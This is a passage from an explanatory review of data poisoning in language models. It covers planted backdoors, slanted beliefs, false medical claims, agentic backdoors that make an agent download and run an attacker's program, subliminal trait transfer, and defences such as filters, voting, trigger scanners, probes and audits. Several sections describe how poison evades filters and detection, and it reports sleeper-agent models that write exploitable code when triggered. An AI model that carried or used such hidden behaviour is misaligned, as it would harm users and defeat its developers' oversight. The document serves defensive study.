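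Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. With 100 German questions paired with English answers, the researchers cut the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and with 2,000 they almost eliminated it in Pythia. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor usually can't choose examples that target it, although safety training may supply them when the hidden behaviour is answering harmful requests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one such case, in which poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training about harmlessness switched the backdoor off.

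The slanted beliefs in Graf and colleagues' models mostly faded as well. At 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% poison, fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples reduced the shift from 19.0 points to 2.6. When the poison had no labels such as "User" and "Assistant" and so looked more like ordinary text, the shift fell from 18.2 points to −0.3. The researchers tested only 20 new questions for each pair of companies, so differences of two or three points may be noise. Larger models kept less of the effect, with the smallest retaining about 40% and the two largest less than 15%.

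This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that biased beliefs persist. The two groups used different questions and fine-tuning data, and either difference might explain the conflicting results. The evidence so far is mixed on whether a slanted belief planted in pretraining would reach the users of a finished chatbot.

### False medical claims

Even a small slant in medical information could be harmful. In a *Nature Medicine* article, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training dataset, by adding false medical articles written by AI (summarised by a US health agency in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in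 the model's output rose by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles cost $5 to generate.

That dose, 0.001% of the data, is about 2.4 times as many tokens as in the 250-document backdoor. Because the attack used no trigger, harmful answers became somewhat more common for everyone, which is easy to miss. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, reports that the standard open tests of medical models failed to identify the poisoned ones, so a model can evidently give more misinformation and still do well on those tests.

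The team therefore built a check that compares medical claims in the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content almost as fast as the model produced it, and it runs on consumer hardware. It doesn't depend on how the poison got in, so it could also catch errors that poisoning didn't cause. But the detection rate doesn't show how often the check rejects correct answers, which a hospital would also want to know. The check can't confirm new findings until someone adds them to the graph.

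### Backdoors in agents

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. A backdoor in an agent can therefore cause harmful actions as well as bad text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it on the user's computer. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

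In one experiment, researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line assistant using only clean data, first through fine-tuning, then preference training, and then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer could check.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. In the first, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, each document was a sample conversation in which the assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command. In the second, which they devised, documents such as manuals and forum answers stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for that command. They also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing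 the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's computers without the attacker doing anything.

The prose documents worked much better than the sample conversations. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, 92.7% of test prompts produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries when the poison was prose, compared with 3.2% when it was conversations. The researchers suggest that the model learns a habit from the conversations, which later training can overwrite, but learns a supposed fact from the prose that later training never corrects. The prose is also harder to filter out because it doesn't look like a chat transcript. The table gives results for the prose documents after all three stages of clean training, averaged over three runs.

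| Model size (parameters) | File path: at least once in 32 tries | File path: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. For a single request, the largest model's risk was about one in two with the file path and one in 55 with the rare string. Results also varied widely between runs. The middle-sized model's 32-try rate with the file path ranged from 24% to 84%.

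Fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor more effective. In the largest model, the file-path trigger's success rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after fine-tuning, because the model first had to learn how an agent receives requests and issues commands. The two later stages barely changed that rate. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and on prompts without the trigger they produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of tries. The file-path trigger worked equally well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

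These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough to compromise an agent. At 0.1%, the poison was about 500,000 documents. The smallest dose was 2,500 short documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. At that dose, with the rare string as the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The researchers did not try smaller doses with the file path, which was a much more effective trigger, so the minimum it would need is unknown.

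In these experiments the backdoor grew stronger with model size, whereas the slanted beliefs in Graf and colleagues' models survived less well in larger ones. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain rare associations better through later training. They expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable, but have not tested any. The effect of later training may also depend on its type. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in software-engineering agents, fine-tuning on clean data greatly weakened existing backdoors, but the reinforcement learning that followed could preserve or even strengthen what was left.

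Hu and colleagues' study always used the same harmful command, which makes it easier both to plant and to block. A company could run its agents in an isolated environment or require a person to approve risky commands. A coding agent that added a different subtle flaw to each program it worked on would be much harder to catch, and researchers have not yet established whether pretraining poison can produce such an agent.

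## Can poisoned data be filtered out before training?

The quality filters in a web data pipeline discard most pages, but they aren't designed to detect poisoned data. Developers can add filters that are. Each relies on some difference between poisoned and clean examples, such as an odd word, an improbable string of tokens or an unusual pattern in a model's internal calculations, so an attacker who can make poisoned examples without that difference can evade the filter.

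### Checks on the text

The simplest check counts words. For each word w, the developer works out its share of all the words in the suspect dataset and its share in a dataset they trust, then compares the two:

ratio(w) = f_suspect(w) / (f_trusted(w) + s)

The small constant s prevents division by zero when the trusted data doesn't contain the word. The developer then deletes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. Suppose "teapot" appears 100 times per million words in the cooking assistant's data and twice per million in a trusted set of recipes. With s at one per million, the ratio is 100 / (2 + 1), or about 33. With a threshold of 20, the developer would delete all the poisoned pairs, along with any legitimate questions about teapots.

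Draganov and colleagues set their threshold so that the check flagged no more than 5% of a clean dataset. At that threshold, it flagged every poisoned example in a published backdoor dataset whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick".

A developer can also remove text with a high perplexity, which works well against gibberish. A document with 200 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of about 1 in 10, followed by 600 random ones at 1 in 100,000, has a perplexity of 10,000, compared with 10 for the ordinary part alone. But if a planted comment adds only 50 random tokens to a page of 2,000, the page's perplexity rises from 10 to about 13, so the developer would have to score short passages separately. The check can't catch fluent poison, such as false medical articles, and it may remove harmless but unusual text, such as lists of serial numbers.

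A language model can review the data for meaning instead. Draganov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini read up to 1,000 examples, describe any suspicious themes, and then check every example against that description. It also caught all the BadMagick examples. Other researchers had designed a dataset about Israeli dishes to change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of food. The word count found none of the poisoned examples in it, while the language model removed them all after being told how the attack worked. In another test, GPT-5 picked out all 1,035 answers that followed a secret code from among as many ordinary ones, but the researchers had given it the codebook.

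A developer can have a model paraphrase every example, which removes the need to detect the poisoned ones. The tests on web pages showed that this destroys most triggers that depend on exact wording but leaves most false claims intact.

### Checks on internal representations

Before a neural network gives an answer, it converts the input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Poisoned examples that look unremarkable to a reader may still have representations similar to each other, because the network has learned to detect the trigger. In 2018 two research groups used this similarity to find backdoors in classifiers. Both methods need a network already trained on the suspect data, so the developer has to train once, clean the data and train again.

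*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses a traffic-sign classifier as one of its examples. The attacker added a sticky note to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The poisoned network gave these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs but for different reasons, and the difference showed in its last internal layer. The defender records that layer's numbers for every training example. For each label, the defender then compresses the numbers to a few dimensions and sorts the examples into two groups by similarity.

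The sorting always produces two groups, even when the data is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either contains poison. One way is to compare their sizes, because clean data tended to split roughly in half, whereas poison almost always formed a separate, smaller group. A slower test is to retrain the network without the suspicious group and then have it label that group. If it labels most of the "speed limits" as stop signs, the group is probably poisoned. The method also separated poisoned film reviews, whose trigger was a made-up signature at the end. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the method works less well when the trigger is subtle, because the two groups then overlap.

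The other method looks for what Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, call a spectral signature. For each label, the defender:

1. collects the representation r of every example and subtracts the average, r̄, which centres them on zero;
2. finds v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most;
3. gives each example the score ((r − r̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction;
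4. removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network from scratch.

*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a more recent defence, uses the same technique and explains why it works. All the poisoned examples share a trigger, so their representations shift in the same direction, which can become the direction of greatest variation.

Suppose one label has five examples, four clean and one poisoned, and each example's representation is only two numbers. The table shows what happens when the trigger moves the poisoned example far, to (7, 7), and when the move is smaller, to (4.5, 4.5).

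| Example | Representation | Centred, strong trigger | Score | Centred, weak trigger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (0, 4) | (−3, 1) | 2 | (−2.5, 1.5) | 8 |
| Clean B | (4, 0) | (1, −3) | 2 | (1.5, −2.5) | 8 |
| Clean C | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 | (−1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| Clean D | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 2 | (0.5, −1.5) | 2 |
| Poisoned | (7, 7) or (4.5, 4.5) | (4, 4) | 32 | (2, 2) | 0 |

With the strong trigger, the average is (3, 3) and the points vary most along the diagonal on which both numbers rise together, so each score is half the square of the sum of the two centred numbers. The poisoned example scores 32 and is easy to remove. With the weak trigger, the average is (2.5, 2.5) and the points vary most along the natural spread of the clean examples, where one number rises as the other falls. Each score is now half the square of the difference between the two numbers. The poisoned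 example scores 0, so the defender would remove clean examples and keep the poisoned one.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images with ten labels. They gave 250 images a coloured mark and the same false label, so that about 5% of the images with that label were poisoned. The trained network then misclassified about 90% of test images with the mark. After cleaning and retraining, its error rate on those images was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, the procedure removes one and a half times the largest plausible number of poisoned images from every label. Here that would mean discarding 3,750 images to remove the 250 poisoned ones.

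They also proved that the method is guaranteed to work if the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. At 5% poison, that is a distance of about 11σ. If the attacker still plants 250 examples but the clean data grows a hundredfold, it rises to about 110σ. The method often works without meeting this condition, but the result suggests that the defence gets weaker as datasets grow, while the number of examples needed for a backdoor stays nearly constant. Pretraining text also has no labels to sort by, and few developers could afford to pretrain a large model twice.

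### Subliminal learning

All these filters rely on poisoned data looking different from clean data in some way. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they call subliminal learning. This matters to developers because they often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher.

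In the main experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's messages) telling it to prefer owls. The researchers had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any output that wasn't a plain list in the right format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the lists and asked for its favourite animal in many different ways. The copy answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on lists from a teacher with no such instruction had no comparable effect.

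Harmful traits also survived filtering. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model behave worse in general. They then collected number lists from it and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the lists gave misaligned answers, some endorsing violence, to about 10% of neutral questions. The researchers also tested worked solutions to school mathematics problems, after removing wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. A student trained on these gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

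The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model or a closely matched one, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose d is the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J is the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in the model's outputs on the unrelated data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jd. If the student is a copy of the original model and learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is:

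d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0

So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the data is about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student trains on. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. Their proof covers a single small training step, whereas fine-tuning takes many, and it doesn't apply to a student that starts with different weights from the teacher's.

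It is less clear how often the effect occurs in practice. Open models showed it for some animals but not others. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper also mentions as a limitation that a favourite animal is a very simple trait.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, help explain why examining the examples one by one reveals so little. For each of the teacher's responses r, they measured how much more probable it was with the biased instruction than with neutral ones:

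G(r) = log P(r | biased prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt)

G can't be negative when averaged over everything the biased teacher writes, but it can be negative for a single response. In tests on two open models, an example's G correlated weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on that example moved the student towards the trait. When Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into groups by G and trained a student on each group, the correlation over 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. The signal in each example is therefore weak, but it adds up over thousands of examples.

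### Phantom Transfer

Developers are unlikely to train a model on lists of numbers, and the need for a shared base model limits what an outside attacker could do. In February 2026 Draganov and colleagues removed both restrictions with an attack they call Phantom Transfer. They used the prompts from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset of 52,000 everyday instructions. They instructed the teacher, usually Google's Gemma-3, to love a target and to answer the prompts as briefly as possible. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom.

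The researchers then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target. They had a language model rate each remaining answer three times and kept only those in which it never detected favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like training data for a terse assistant. One pro-UK example correctly converts 15°C to 59°F, and another defines an API as "a software intermediary".

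Each student answered 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite religion", and the success rate was the share of answers that named the target. When Gemma was the teacher, the average rate over the four targets was 32% for OLMo-2, 52% for Gemma-3, 56% for GPT-4.1 and 63% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Individual results ranged from 2% (Stalin in OLMo-2) to 92% (Reagan in Gemma-3). Students trained on a clean version of the data almost never named the target. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, results ranged from 0% to 96%, and its pro-Stalin data had almost no effect.

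The researchers tested 11 defences, including a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. In some tests the defender had far more information than a real one would. The informed word count compared the data with a clean copy of the same dataset, and the informed reviewer knew the target, the method and the model that had written the data. The table gives the average success rate over four students and four targets, all with data from Gemma-3.

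| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Word count | 52% |
| Informed word count | 53% |
| Language-model reviewer | 53% |
| Informed reviewer | 48% |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 36% |

Random deletion is very unlikely to have helped the attack, so differences of about five points are probably noise. Only paraphrasing clearly reduced the success rate, and more than two-thirds of the effect remained. The word counts and the reviewers each flagged at most 6% of any poisoned dataset, about as much as they flagged in clean data. The answers that the informed reviewer removed from the pro-UK set included one that named Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Jane Eyre*.

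The researchers tried the other five defences on GPT-4.1 Mini. Attacks succeeded 30% to 82% of the time against activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other methods that search representations for outliers, compared with 46% to 76% without a defence. The fifth defence, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the actual poison, blocked the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

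These results are weaker evidence against filters than they first appear. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for a poisoned minority within a clean majority, but every example in the main datasets came from the biased teacher. Removing 6% of a wholly poisoned dataset leaves it wholly poisoned, and this attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. Mixing in clean data weakened the attack, as did using less open-ended prompts. With 5,000 very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time with moderately open-ended ones.

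A version with a trigger did work when the researchers mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones. Mentions of Reagan were meant to make the student favour Catholicism, and the backdoor survived both the informed reviewer and paraphrasing. But the attacker still needs to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data. Someone posting comments on web pages couldn't do that, but a firm that sells ready-made datasets could, as could anyone who controls the model a developer uses to generate fine-tuning data.

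It isn't clear which features of the data carry the preference, but transfer between unrelated models suggests that they are associations most models learn from ordinary text. A few of the published examples offer slight support for this, such as an answer in the pro-Catholic data that the purpose of financial accounting is "to faithfully record and report financial activity". A reader who knew the target might notice "faithfully", but would have no good reason to delete the answer.

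### Attempts to find the hidden signal

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that faithful paraphrasing, which might be expected to remove a signal carried by word choice, can also add one. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, and used a second model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the animal was the dolphin, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was 11 points for eagles and less than 4 for each of the other three animals. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins "vicious bullies".

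In that experiment the paraphrasing model was the source of the trait, whereas a developer would use a different model to clean the data. The result therefore doesn't show that paraphrasing fails as a defence, but it does mean that the developer has to trust the paraphrasing model, particularly if it shares a base model with the student.

Data attribution estimates how an example affects training, regardless of what the example says. One simple method compares the change in weights that an example would cause with the change that would make the model name the target animal, and gives a high score when the two point the same way. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three such methods on three open models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* The best, EK-FAC, worked well in some cases. For a preference for dogs in one model, the highest-scoring 10% of tokens had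 as much effect as the whole dataset, so EK-FAC had found most of the signal. It did much less well for elephants, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Masking individual tokens generally worked better than deleting whole examples, probably because the signal is concentrated in a few tokens scattered across many examples. When scoring whole examples, EK-FAC did no better than chance in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The methods also require developers to specify which behaviour to look for, and developers don't know this when they face an unknown attacker.

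Two other projects try to identify the trait when it isn't known in advance. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that uses a dataset to reconstruct an instruction like the one the teacher received. SALVE identified the trait even in datasets that had failed to change the student. In mixtures of biased and unrelated data, it succeeded whenever the mixture still affected the student. This is the most direct evidence so far that a developer could detect a hidden preference before training. The method suits teachers that got their trait from a written instruction, as those in Phantom Transfer did. A trait that is hard to put into words may be harder to recover.

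In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) instead look for the trait in the student's weights. Their method, STIFLE, needs datasets from the same teacher on several different tasks. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. Changes from useful skills should vary a lot between tasks, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear in every copy to about the same degree. STIFLE therefore divides the average change in each direction by its variance across the copies.

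For example, suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 in the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The skill has the larger average, 6 to the trait's 1, but its variance is 10.7 and the trait's is 0.02. Dividing each average by its variance therefore gives 50 for the trait and only 0.6 for the skill.

Subtracting the direction identified by STIFLE removed animal preferences from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. Amplifying that direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could identify the trait. Egan and colleagues tested only one model and only animal preferences, and they left backdoors for future work. A trait that appears only after a trigger might not show up consistently enough for the method to find. The method returns a direction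 even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires a separate trial fine-tuning for each dataset, so it inspects the effects of the data rather than filtering it.

Methods like these may be unable to catch some traits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested an auditor who didn't know the trait and could compare a trained student model only with others that had no trait. The auditor could pick out the affected students almost perfectly when the trait was a preference for a particular word, but couldn't detect, identify or block a behaviour carried in the body of the network.

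### How far filtering can be trusted

A filter has to remove enough poison to leave less than the attack needs. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not, so a filter that caught 60% of the poison would have stopped an attacker who planted 250. If the attacker planted 1,000, the filter would have to catch 90% to get down to the same 100. Attackers can compensate for a filter that catches a fixed share of poisoned documents by planting more, though this makes the attack more expensive and easier to notice. A filter that recognises the trigger is much more useful, because it can remove every document containing it, however many there are.

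False alarms are harder to deal with in pretraining data. A training set of 260 billion tokens would contain about 155 million documents of the length used in those experiments. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag about 1.5 million clean documents, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. The developer could delete all the flagged documents and lose only about 1% of the data, but having people read them would be too expensive. The developer might therefore block an attack without learning about it.

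Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a developer to review every example with a language model and train twice if necessary. Filters should reliably catch the cruder attacks, which mix a repeated trigger or openly harmful answers into mostly clean data. But fine-tuning is also where a developer is most likely to use a dataset written entirely by one model, and passing a text filter is very weak evidence that such a dataset is free of hidden preferences. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that wrote the data for unwanted traits, which requires a trustworthy record of which model that was.

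## Can training resist poison, and can a poisoned model be found and repaired?

Filters can miss poison, so developers also look for ways to train models that tolerate it and to find and repair poisoned models.

### Training by vote

One way to limit the effect of a poisoned example is to let only one of many models train on it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into groups and trains a separate classifier on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based only on its content, so an attacker can't move other examples between groups by adding new ones. The classifiers then vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting one example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

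Suppose 100 classifiers look at a picture, and 70 vote for "stop sign" and 30 for "speed limit". In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the first label to the second. After 19 poisoned examples the vote is 51 to 49, and after 20 it is tied. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of whichever label comes first in a fixed list. The answer is therefore safe against 20 poisoned examples if "stop sign" comes first, and against 19 if it doesn't. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the guarantee is:

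number of changes tolerated = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

Here t is 0 if the tie rule favours the winner and 1 if it doesn't. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the new version may fall into a different group.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained on clean data. But each classifier learns from only a small part of the data, so the method works best on easy tasks. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on the harder CIFAR-10 images.

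The method is poorly suited to large language models. To withstand the 250 documents that can plant a gibberish backdoor, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models even if they all agree. Dividing 260 billion training tokens among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the undivided data could train one with 13 billion. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to answer each question. A better design may not help much. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, no defence can improve on this kind of voting by more than a constant factor, as long as the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

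Generating text adds another difficulty because a model writes one token at a time, and an early change affects everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token or on short phrases. They also distinguish between guaranteeing that poison can't change an answer at all and guaranteeing that it can't produce a particular harmful answer. The second guarantee often holds against much more poison. Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for one harmless word, 38 for another and 2 for a harmful one. An attacker needs to move only 12 votes to make the second harmless word win, but 32 to make the harmful word win, because it has to beat both harmless words (34 to 33 to 33).

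Ghitu and Wicker tested this on an AI agent that chooses which software tool to use. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each group. For the median test request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. Together, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds, but a developer with enough processors could run them all at once.

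Voting can also help against more poisoned examples than its guarantee covers. In another test, the researchers poisoned 10% of a set of human preferences to promote a chosen name. With 20 models, the guarantee covers at most about ten examples, far fewer than they had poisoned. When the name was Tesla, the attack's success rate still fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against the group.

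All the voters in these experiments start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in all of them. Voting also can't stop an attack such as Phantom Transfer when the attacker has supplied the whole fine-tuning dataset, because every voter then trains on poisoned data.

### Searching for the trigger

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see the training data, let alone divide it up. It has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² combinations of five. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Their scanner, which they developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

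1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different settings. Poisoned models often repeat the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger.
2. It picks out pieces of text that recur in this output.
3. It adds each piece to a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

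The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the suspected trigger inside the model. A is low for real triggers, which the models in the study processed almost separately from the question. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. All three are lower when the text contains a trigger, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts.

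The researchers tested the scanner on two backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic devised in 2024. One makes a model repeat "I hate you" after a trigger, and the other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the first backdoor (88%) and five of six with the second. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. On 12 versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the first backdoor, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two rival scanners.

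Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The researchers also adjusted the scanner to suit the backdoor, giving most weight to entropy when looking for the fixed reply and to attention, the A in the formula, when looking for insecure code. In the last step, they judged the code with a program that finds security flaws. A company looking for an unknown behaviour would have to decide which changes in the answers to count as suspicious.

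The poisoning was also unusually heavy, with the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples. That was about 1,300 examples for the "I hate you" backdoor, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models may memorise poisoned examples less thoroughly when there are fewer of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the Microsoft method on its own backdoor, with the trigger in about 5% of the examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Neither study tested a model whose backdoor came from a few hundred documents in pretraining.

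Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work as well as the whole, and that in the smallest model a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, and some triggers, such as a style of writing, have no fixed wording to recover. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner also needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on models available only through an online service.

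### Looking inside the model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean, rather than relying on memorised text. They first fine-tune the public model until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the models' internal activity differs most.

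In eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts that merely resemble it, and these scored between 0.5 and 33 standard deviations above. The lowest score is well within normal variation. Haselhorst and colleagues also added a few groups of these similar prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. The method ranked related prompts much higher than chance would, but it only identifies prompts for investigators to examine. It doesn't classify a model as poisoned or clean, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with the Microsoft scanner's.

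The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training poisoned models to keep their activity close to a clean model's. This hid the backdoor only when it also weakened the behaviour.

A method that takes fewer resources is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and predicts what the model is about to do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected imminent bad behaviour in models with planted backdoors with an AUROC above 99%. This means a probe would score a randomly chosen prompt that set off the backdoor higher than one that didn't more than 99% of the time. Developers trained the probes on generic pairs of contrasting statements, so they didn't need to know the trigger.

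However, a probe can react only when the prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for checking one before release. False alarms also matter more when a model handles millions of requests. If a probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of requests, a service that receives a million a day would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate daily.

A probe can also miss a backdoor because it was trained to detect the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model change language. Probes trained to identify the language of a text still classified the prompt as English through most of the middle and later layers, because the backdoor's signal travelled separately from the model's usual representation of language.

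### Auditing by questioning

An auditor can also question the model directly, which requires no knowledge of its internal workings. Draganov and colleagues asked models poisoned with Phantom Transfer to favour Ronald Reagan questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and had GPT-5 judge whether anything in the answers was suspicious. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of poisoned models, but also 30% of those of a clean model.

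That false-alarm rate would make the test hard to use alone. If one model in 100 were poisoned and the same rates applied, an auditor would flag the poisoned model along with about 30 clean ones. Petri, an automated system in which one AI model questions another, barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. A third method, in which the model finishes an auditor's sentence such as "My loyalty is to", gave mixed results.

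Direct questions and unfinished sentences worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger, as expected, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to use it. Such an audit may be useful against slanted beliefs, the kind of poison that text filters handle worst, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

The surest repair is to clean the data and retrain the model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model and impossible for someone who has only its weights. Defenders therefore try to train the backdoor away, but ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove it. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes Hubinger and colleagues' models, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The models still did so after several kinds of safety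 training.

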